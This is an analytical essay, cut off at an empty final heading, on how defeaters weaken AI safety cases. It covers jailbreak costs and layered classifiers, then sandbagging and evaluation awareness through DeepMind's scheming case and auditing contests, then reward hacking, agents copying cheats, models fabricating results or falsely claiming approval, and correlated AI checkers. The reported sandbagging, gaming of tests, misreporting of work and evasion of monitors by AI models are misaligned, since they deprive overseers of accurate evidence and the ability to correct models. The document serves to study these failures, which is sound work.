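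*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, compares four models as of July under identical conditions. It measures how much money an attacker would need to jailbreak each one reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. The novices in the safeguards paper have up to $30,000, so $300 would be about 1 percent of the largest budget, and it would be hard to argue that the cost deters many of them.

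### Why the same filters may not be enough for the next model

A safeguards argument can fail without any new jailbreak. In the invented example, 0.1 percent of the people who get past the safeguards cause a serious harm. If a more capable model raised that to 0.3 percent, the expected number of harms would be 0.03 per year, above the limit of 0.02, even though the safeguards worked as well as before. To get back under the limit, the developer would have to cut the share of attempts that get through from 1 percent to less than 0.67 percent.

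Anthropic made a decision of this kind when it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic treated its own safeguards claim as unsupported even though this delayed some launches. Outsiders can't easily check the decision without knowing what the standard is and how far short of it the classifiers fell.

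### Do other layers absorb the break?

Developers can reply that a jailbreak gets past only one layer of defence and that the other layers will stop the attacker. Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers and the model's own refusals to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an attack gets through only where the holes line up.

How much the layers help depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each of three layers misses one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if an attack that beats one layer has an even chance of beating each of the others, the share is 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as high. Attackers also look for attacks that beat every layer, so the failure rate on randomly chosen attacks will understate the risk. And if they can work on the layers one at a time, the effort adds up instead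 of multiplying, so three layers that each take 10 hours to beat would take 30 hours in total.

Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence about shared failures. They compared two classifiers that read the text of a conversation with a probe, a small program that reads the protected model's internal activity. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the scores of the two text classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the stronger one's. Combining the probe with that classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, even though the probe costs almost nothing to run. A different kind of layer was worth more than another of the same kind. (They chose the weights for each combination using the same exchanges on which they measured success, which flatters the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.)

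Yet the final system runs the two layers in sequence rather than as independent checks. To save money, the probe screens all traffic and passes only about 5.5 percent of it to the text classifier. An attack that the probe misses never reaches the classifier, so an attacker only has to get past the probe. The designers compensate by making the probe very sensitive, so that it passes on about 110 times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses.

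Bans and patches can depend on the same classifiers. In the safeguards paper, the developer suspends users whose requests the classifiers repeatedly flag. Someone searching for a jailbreak will fail often and risk a ban, but someone who copies a finished one may never trigger a flag. Bans therefore slow the discovery of jailbreaks more than their spread. The developer patches jailbreaks that the output classifier catches, that appear on the internet or that someone submits for a reward. If an attack gets past the classifier and its users keep it private, the developer won't know to patch it.

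Layers also share the software that connects them. During the bounty programme for the prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (roughly a hundred words) reach the user before the answer stopped. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

Whether other layers of protection can still support the safety argument depends on which layers the attacker beat. If a researcher gets past one filter tested alone, the remaining layers may well stop the attack, and the top-level claim may still hold. But participants in Anthropic's tests attacked the refusals and classifiers together, so a successful jailbreak had already beaten all of them. Citing those layers again to lower the risk estimate would count them twice. Only protections that the test left out,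 such as bans, patches and the practical difficulty of carrying out an attack, can still lower it.

A developer can check how many attacks one layer stops by switching off another and repeating the tests. In Anthropic's 2025 summary of tests with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 4.4 percent succeeded with the classifiers on, and 86 percent succeeded with them off, when the model's own refusals were the only defense.

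## What does a sandbagging finding do to an argument that a model is incapable?

A low score supports the argument that a model is incapable only if the model tried. The more often a capable model would sandbag, or underperform on purpose, the less support a low score provides. An example with invented numbers illustrates this using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

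Suppose a developer thinks, before any testing, that there is an 80 percent chance that a model is incapable of some dangerous task. An incapable model fails the test 99 percent of the time, and a capable model that tries its best fails 10 percent of the time. The model takes the test and fails. The chance that it is incapable is now

0.80 × 0.99 / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.792 / 0.812 ≈ 0.975

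Now suppose a capable model would underperform on purpose 30 percent of the time and always fail when it did. Its overall chance of failing rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37, and the same formula gives about 0.91. The table adds a case in which nine in ten capable models would sandbag.

| Capable models that would sandbag | Chance that a capable model fails | Chance that the model is incapable, after it fails |
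|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.975 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The model's score is the same in every row. In the last row, a capable model is almost as likely to fail as an incapable one, so the result raises the developer's confidence that the model is incapable by only about one percentage point. The possibility of sandbagging undercuts the argument by cancelling the support that the test gave, but it doesn't rebut the claim because it provides no evidence of ability. Confidence therefore doesn't drop below the original 80 percent.

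After a sandbagging finding, the claim that the model is incapable rests almost entirely on what the developer believed before the test. For a new and stronger model, the developer might start out 20 percent confident that it is incapable, instead of 80. A failed test would then raise that confidence to about 71 percent if the model certainly tried, but only to about 21 percent if nine in ten capable models would sandbag. Sandbagging therefore weakens the argument most when the developer has little evidence besides the test scores.

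The 30 and 90 percent figures are the hardest to estimate. They are rates among capable models, so a long record of genuine failures by weak models is little help in estimating them.

### When the finding also shows ability

Suppose a score of 50 percent counts as dangerous, and testers discover the sandbagging when training the model on a few correct answers raises its score from 10 percent to 70 percent. This finding undercuts the evidence for the inability claim and also rebuts the claim itself, because the testers have now seen the model do the task. If the score had risen only to 20 percent, the model would still have been sandbagging, but it might be incapable of anything dangerous. A report of sandbagging should therefore include how much the model underperformed.

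Claims about deception are a special case. If a developer claims that a model can't recognise its situation and mislead its overseers, a confirmed case of sandbagging is a counterexample, even if the test was on an unrelated subject such as chemistry. The same finding is weaker evidence against a claim that the model lacks expert-level stealth, because the testers caught the model.

The overlap between the skill being tested and the skill needed to sandbag also affects the calculation. A model could know a lot of chemistry without being able to hide it. But any model that would pass a test of stealth if it tried has, by definition, much of the skill it needs to sandbag on that test, though it would still need a reason to do so.

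### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in May 2025, depended on tests of this kind. In outline:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to learn about its own circumstances and use that knowledge.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
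- Therefore it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The bar for stealth is high because DeepMind expected to oversee AI systems about as closely as it oversees employees, with measures such as code review and security monitoring. In its view, these measures stop all but the most skilled human saboteurs.

The evidence for the second step came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In each stealth test, a model had a main task and an illicit side task to complete without getting caught. Vika, Emmons and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming* that the most capable models passed two of the stealth tests and two of the situational awareness tests. In one stealth test, the model acts as a personal assistant and tries to make its user miss a meeting. Models almost never completed two of the four steps, while human participants always completed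 at least three.

The argument needs the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so it fails only if both claims of inability are wrong. Sandbagging could make both wrong at once, because the same model took all sixteen tests. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model has both abilities and hid them throughout, the chance that both claims are wrong is at least 5 percent. If each claim had a 10 percent chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, that chance would be only 1 percent.

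DeepMind's argument also can't rely on a 2025 model having had no motive to sandbag. Its top-level claim is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", so the argument has to work for a model with bad goals, which might well have a motive. DeepMind could answer that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness needed to sandbag without getting caught. But that answer assumes the conclusion unless some evidence for it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

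### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists 20 defeaters and marks 10 of them as already noted by DeepMind. Sandbagging accounts for two of those ten, one against the stealth results and one against the situational awareness results. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had acknowledged the model might be sandbagging but then treated the scores as reliable, without trying any technique to counter sandbagging or estimating how much the conclusion depended on the model not sandbagging.

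Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence by asking whether each result was more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. Bayes' rule uses the same comparison, but the reviewers gave no numbers because they thought any numbers would be too subjective. They used verbal grades instead:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
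| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the situational awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

Sandbagging is only one reason the grades drop at the step from test results to the model's abilities. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one problem, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it lacks persistence or handles software tools badly. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers thought two gave real support to DeepMind's claim and another two were weak evidence against it. In one of the latter two, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being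 detected.

The reviewers then wrote a counter-case, a structured argument that the original conclusion is unjustified, without claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous. They argued that the tests record what a model does, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it but is sandbagging. They also argued that systems capable of severe harm typically need evidence of failure rates around one in a billion, which no known method can establish by testing a system from the outside. By that standard, tests alone could never justify releasing such a system, even if the model weren't sandbagging. The sandbagging objection is narrower and more useful, because a developer could respond to it with further experiments.

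They also attacked the first step of the argument, that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents in which nobody was hiding anything, so they weaken the broadly worded top-level claim, which covers any severe harm by a misaligned model, more than the claim about scheming. The Knight Capital loss also falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion.

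### The developer's side

DeepMind claimed less than some of these critics assume. In its paper, it said to take the human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt" and called the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". It limited the argument to the models it tested and their immediate successors within four months, a period that is long over. DeepMind also expected later models to acquire the missing abilities, and planned to switch at that point to an argument based on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

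The argument's purpose was unclear too. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests that it played some part in the release. But DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the paper had supported a deployment decision or was research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. They also praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, and noted that they could review it only because DeepMind had published it.

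The failures offer some support for DeepMind's reading. Models often failed the situational awareness tests because they didn't notice that something was limiting them, or noticed but didn't try anything. This was probably ordinary incompetence, given how much trouble models of that period had with long tasks. But a model that was pretending not to notice would leave the same record. DeepMind's argument was probably right about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it gave readers who suspected sandbagging no reason to change their minds.

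### Can models tell when they are being tested?

A model that underperformed everywhere would be useless and fairly harmless. To hide an ability during tests and use it later, a model has to tell tests from real use, at least roughly. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed-source families (from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) the newest model scored highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of DeepMind's argument, was one of the two lowest at 0.76, which is still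 well above guessing.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This limit holds only if the model answers honestly. A model that hides its other abilities could also hide its ability to recognise tests, and no published work of this kind has checked whether models do this.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the internal activity of six open models instead of asking them. In every model, a simple measurement of that activity separated test questions from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But when a second model graded their answers to questions from an honesty benchmark, it found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers. The internal signal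 also hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The signal may partly reflect differences in subject and style between exam questions and casual chats, and the models were much smaller than the leading ones. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's silence about a test as evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

A model can recognise a test without sandbagging on it, but evaluation awareness removes one obstacle to sandbagging. It therefore raises the plausible rate of sandbagging in the calculation without showing what the rate is. Apollo Research states in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* that models' growing awareness of tests makes the tests less useful. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

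### Can testers catch a sandbagging model?

The most realistic published attempt to detect sandbagging is a pair of contests run mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). In each contest, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The red team could switch the sandbagging off, so everyone could check afterwards what each model could really do.

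The blue team did fairly well in a practice round with simple models, catching one of the two sandbaggers and accusing none of the honest models. It did badly in the final contest, which again had two sandbaggers and three honest models. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activity, it classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar fit for release, although Cedar was sandbagging on nearly everything.

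One of the honest models was a small, weak model that the red team had altered to look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that apparent size and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95 percent, though the team probably exaggerated because the scoring rules rewarded confident answers. Testers who judge a low score against what they expect of the model can therefore make the opposite mistake to DeepMind's and take a real lack of ability for sandbagging.

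In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test brought out its full performance on that test, and the team changed its verdict on Cedar. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Later analysis showed that the same training would have exposed the other sandbagger, Oak.

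Training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging. One gained 10 percentage points on a difficult science test, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The size of the jump also doesn't measure how much ability a model hid. Sandbagging lowered Oak's score on a set of hacking exercises by 13 percentage points, but training raised it by about 35.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. This helps inability arguments, because a developer who wants to show that a model can't do something needs its best score, and can use the score after training without knowing whether a model that improved had been sandbagging. The false alarms that made the blue team's verdicts unreliable would at worst make the developer too cautious.

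But the evidence for this remedy is thin. The final contest had only two sandbaggers, and a method that worked on half of all sandbaggers would work on both of them a quarter of the time. The red team had trained the models to underperform, whereas a model that sandbagged strategically without being trained to might resist training, or might reveal the plan in its reasoning. Training on one kind of test also did nothing to reveal Oak's ability on another, so a developer would have to repeat the training for every test that matters.

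Anthropic looks for sandbagging by having a model grade a sample of test transcripts. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to a summary titled *Sandbagging*, another Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. If a check of this size finds nothing, visible signs of sandbagging probably occur in fewer than 3 transcripts per 1,000. The check can't detect sandbagging without visible signs, and Cedar left none that the blue team could find. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* reports that Anthropic thinks it unlikely that a model would sandbag and never mention it in its reasoning, but objects that this could stop being true exactly when the danger becomes serious. Taylor and colleagues are closer to Anthropic's view of today's models, which they think probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without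 special training, though they offer no strong assurance.

In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) tried to detect sandbagging from test scores alone. They studied a mathematical model of a decision-maker, not a language model. The agent chooses one of five actions in each of 50 consecutive tests. Its most dangerous action scores 78.4 points on average and its safest 2.4. If the agent's total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise they release it, and it can take its highest-scoring dangerous action for a set number of further rounds. The agent is designed to score as many points as possible, so its best strategy is usually to hold back during the tests and collect points after release.

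Dyer and colleagues distinguish this agent from a harmless one that always takes the safest action by comparing how probable a sequence of scores is under each explanation. In simulations with a limit of 500 points, this worked almost perfectly, because the sandbagger could take some dangerous actions during the tests within the limit, and did. With a limit of 100 points, the method was almost useless once the agent could expect 100 free rounds after release, because the sandbagger's best strategy was then to behave almost exactly like the harmless agent.

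So a strict limit made the sandbagger harder to detect. It also made the evaluation unfair to the harmless agent, which would average 2.4 points per test, or 120 over 50 tests. Given the paper's probabilities, the harmless agent would reach the 100-point limit a little more than half the time.

Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping agents from knowing how strict the limit is or how much freedom follows release. That may be difficult with models that have read about their developers' safety policies. Evaluators must also know the agent's options and goals for the method to work, and Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent aware of the method could adapt to it. Their work proves that score patterns can be informative under some conditions, but no developer could yet use it to support a claim about a real model.

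### What would refute the defeater?

The objection that the model may have been sandbagging is too vague to refute. A more precise version is that the model scored below the danger threshold on these tasks but can score above it. A developer can test that by training a copy of the model on correct solutions to the same kind of task and measuring it again. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues had already included further training in their standard inability argument, but the reviewers of DeepMind's argument found no such step in it.

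In the worst row of the earlier table, a failed test left an 81 percent chance that the model was incapable. Suppose that training lifts a capable model above the threshold 95 percent of the time and an incapable one 2 percent of the time. If the score stays below the threshold after training, the chance that the model is incapable rises to about 99 percent. If the score goes above the threshold, the chance falls to about 8 percent, which rebuts the inability claim.

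This result depends on training working on 95 percent of capable models. If it worked on only half, a score that stayed low after training would raise confidence that the model is incapable to about 90 percent instead of 99. A developer can estimate this rate by making sandbagging versions of its own model, as the red team did, and counting how many the training exposes. The estimate would be too high if real cases are harder to expose, as with planted weaknesses in a search for attacks.

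Some abilities don't suit this approach. Nobody can write out the correct solution to an open-ended research problem in advance. To test for stealth, the developer would have to train a copy of the model to deceive people. This is possible in a sealed setting, but a high score afterwards might mean that the training taught the skill rather than revealed it. That ambiguity doesn't matter if attackers or the model itself could acquire the skill just as easily after release. If they couldn't, the developer may be giving up a true claim that the original model is incapable.

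Measuring signs of deception in a model's internal activity could help where training can't. In the contest, this was the only method in the first phase that pointed clearly to Cedar, but the blue team ignored it because false alarms on other models had made it hard to trust. Finding no such signs would also have been weak evidence against sandbagging, because the method failed to detect Oak's.

A developer could also try to show that the model can't recognise the tests. This looks like the least promising approach for current models, because the newest ones are the best at recognising tests, and a developer can't be sure from a model's own answers whether it has recognised one. Tests built from real user requests would be harder to recognise, but a developer can't find many real requests for help with a catastrophe.

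## What does reward hacking call into question?

Suppose a developer learns that its coding model has been passing some tests by exploiting the scoring program. The developer then has reason to discard those scores. If it also trained the model with similar scoring programs, had the model review safety work, and used several copies of it to check one another, the finding casts doubt on those three parts of the safety case as well.

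| Part of the safety case | What reward hacking does to it | Kind of defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | The record may include tasks that the model never really completed | Undermining |
| The claim that training rewarded the intended behaviour | If the model earned rewards by hacking during training, the claim is false | Rebutting |
| Safety research or reviews done by the model | The model may have reported work that it didn't do | Undermining |
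| The claim that several AI checkers fail independently | The checkers may share the habit, or one trick may fool them all | Rebutting against this claim, which undercuts the step from "all the checkers agree" to "the system is safe" |

### Gamed scores

Hacking rates vary widely between tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an independent group that measures what AI models can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, or about 30 percent of runs, and o3 hacked in every run of one of these tasks. METR suspects that the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could read the whole scoring function, though these tasks may also have been harder. A safety case that gave only an average rate would hide this difference.

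Both rates may be too low. METR compared two ways of finding hacks in an earlier model's runs: inspecting unusually high scores, and having another model read the transcripts. Together they found five hacks, but only two were found by both methods.

Gamed scores usually do little to weaken an inability argument, because successful hacks make the model look more capable than it is. If a model scores only 30 percent with the help of hacks, and the danger threshold is 50 percent, removing the hacks won't bring it closer to the threshold. The one exception is that many attempts to hack fail, and a model that spent its time on one might otherwise have solved the task honestly, in which case its score understates its ability.

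Correcting a score for reward hacking can distort it more than the hacking did. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. Counting the runs with cheating as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

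METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for ranking models, but it is the least cautious choice for an inability argument, because a model that cheats on a task might also be able to do it properly. A developer making such an argument should use the highest figure. If that figure is over the threshold, the test no longer supports the claim. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

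Sometimes the hack itself demonstrates a dangerous ability. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. The test scores were useless afterwards, but the attack would rebut any claim that the models could not carry out cyberattacks.

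### What training rewarded

A trustworthiness argument usually relies on the claim that training rewarded the behaviour the designers wanted. Strictly speaking, a single rewarded hack makes this claim false. But a few hacks among millions of training attempts might make no difference in practice, so the strength of the argument depends on what the model learned from them.

Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid published the best-known study of this in November 2025. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable loopholes, which they described to the models in prompts or specially written training documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to hack also began to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research. Ordinary training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but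 not from more complex tasks, according to Rogero. A developer who tested such a model only in conversation would therefore have accurate results, but they wouldn't support a claim about how the model behaves as an agent.

The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but it doesn't go on to misbehave in other ways. One explanation is that the model is following instructions when it hacks, so training doesn't reward it for disobeying them. Researchers don't yet understand the effect well.

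Attempts to reproduce the study have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used open models because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training. Most of their models learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the runs they list, the average rate of misaligned behaviour across six tests ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 percent. Much of the misaligned behaviour came from a single test, in which the model can gain influence by falsely accusing a human colleague of a compliance violation. One model did so 71 percent of the time and another never did.

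Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, repeating the training five times for each condition. The hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

They also tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than the models without this training, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. Interviewing a model about its values therefore seems a poor way to predict what later training will teach it.

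The link between hacking and wider misbehaviour is probably real, but nobody can yet predict how strong it will be in a given model. Inoculation prompting doesn't remove that uncertainty. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) warns that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. So a developer who finds rewarded hacks has to test its own model for wider misbehaviour.

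A falling rate of detected hacking is also ambiguous, because METR warned in 2025 that penalising every detected hack could teach a model to hack in ways the detector misses. In 2026, METR said that GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour was reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less.

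OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Better training may well explain most of the drop in flags, and other tests in the system card support this explanation. But we can't tell from the number of flags whether a model misbehaves less or hides its misbehavior better.

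### Safety work done by the model

When a model runs an experiment and writes up the results, its report is evidence, as a test score is, and can be false in the same way. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." If such a model wrote part of the safety case, a reviewer has to ask which results somebody else has checked.

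METR thinks safety research is especially vulnerable to reward hacking. A researcher who wants a faster program can time it, but there is no comparable way to measure whether a model has good intentions. Reward hacking could therefore hold back automated safety research while automated work on making models more capable continues.

Asking the model whether it cheated is not enough. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its own hacking plans fitted the user's intentions, o3 said each time that it did not. But the AI Security Institute found in 2026 that models did not reliably report cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Every model the institute had tested for cheating had attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1 percent.

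Reward hacking casts less doubt on work that someone can check without trusting the model that did it. If a proof checker that the model can't alter accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the model was trying to be helpful or to score points. But when a model reports that it read a thousand transcripts and found nothing worrying, the report's reliability depends almost entirely on whether the model read them carefully.

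### Three lines of evidence with one weakness

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several protections at once, as when a flood stops both the main pump and the backup pump in the same basement. Reward hacking can do this to evidence. Suppose a safety case relies on a test score, an AI reviewer's report and an experiment run by a model. Each has a 0.1 chance of wrongly indicating that the system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

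0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now add a 5 percent chance that reward hacking has corrupted all three. In the other 95 percent of cases, the original calculation still applies:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

The chance that all the evidence is wrong has risen about fiftyfold. A small part of the increase comes from each line of evidence being less reliable, with an error rate of 0.145 instead of 0.1. But three independent lines with that error rate would all be wrong only about 0.3 percent of the time, so most of the increase comes from the shared cause.

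A fourth line of evidence with the same weakness, such as another AI reviewer, would barely help, because the result could never fall below 0.05 no matter how many were added. A fourth line that reward hacking couldn't affect, such as an inspection by people who don't rely on the model's output, would reduce the result to about 0.005, even if the inspectors were also wrong one time in ten.

The independence of AI checkers is doubtful even without reward hacking. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge about 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

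9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. (The resemblance to the 0.051 above is a coincidence.)

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In the second study, mixing leading commercial models with open ones gave the most independent information. Using more capable models may make the problem worse, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

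These studies measured ordinary mistakes, and some items are hard for everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested copies of the same model on predicting a teammate in a card game, attributes most of the shared failures to this difficulty. The reason hardly matters for a safety case, because agreement between checkers is weak evidence whenever they fail on the same items. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, nobody can identify an error common to all the checkers from their scores alone. A developer therefore needs some cases in which people have established the right answer by other means.

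### How hacking spreads between agents

Checkers that start out independent can lose that independence if they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents, using six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by writing code to suit it.

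When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, in which code that passed the tests was labelled "accepted". In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

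Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked well unless the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted, in which case 82 percent of agents still cheated.

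These effects may be larger or smaller in other systems. Of the agents, 16,129 ran on one OpenAI model, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Still, the experiments undercut any argument that a model will behave well in a team because it behaved well alone.

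The reviewer that caught 171 of 172 cheats was the same model as the agents that cheated readily. A model's tendency to hack is therefore a reason to check its reviews, but not enough reason to assume they are worthless. Vaid didn't test whether reviewers copy one another's approvals, so a developer would be wise to collect their verdicts separately.

### Do hacks in training matter after release?

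A developer might reply that a model learns to hack where a program scores its work, and that customers don't score it this way. Several results above support this. o3's hacking rate depended heavily on the task, perhaps because the model could see the scoring function. In Vaid's networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. METR described the hacks it saw in 2025 as relatively benign, because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

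But related behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2 percent of them, and severe evasion of oversight in about 2 percent. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, and a safety case might cite that kind of record. A company that ran 10,000 similar sessions a day could expect about 200 severe cases of each kind. Because the sessions were real, the results are also much less affected by the agents' ability to recognise tests.

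Telling a model that the work is important doesn't reliably stop reward hacking either. METR told o3 that scientists would use its program in research on Alzheimer's disease and asked it not to take shortcuts. o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with 16 of 20 under the original instructions. METR concedes that the model could probably tell the scenario was artificial.

The habit sometimes persists within a single job. When Vaid gave agents a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. So the reply may hold for a particular product, especially one that starts each task afresh and doesn't show the model a score, but the developer has to show that it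 does.

### Narrowing the doubt

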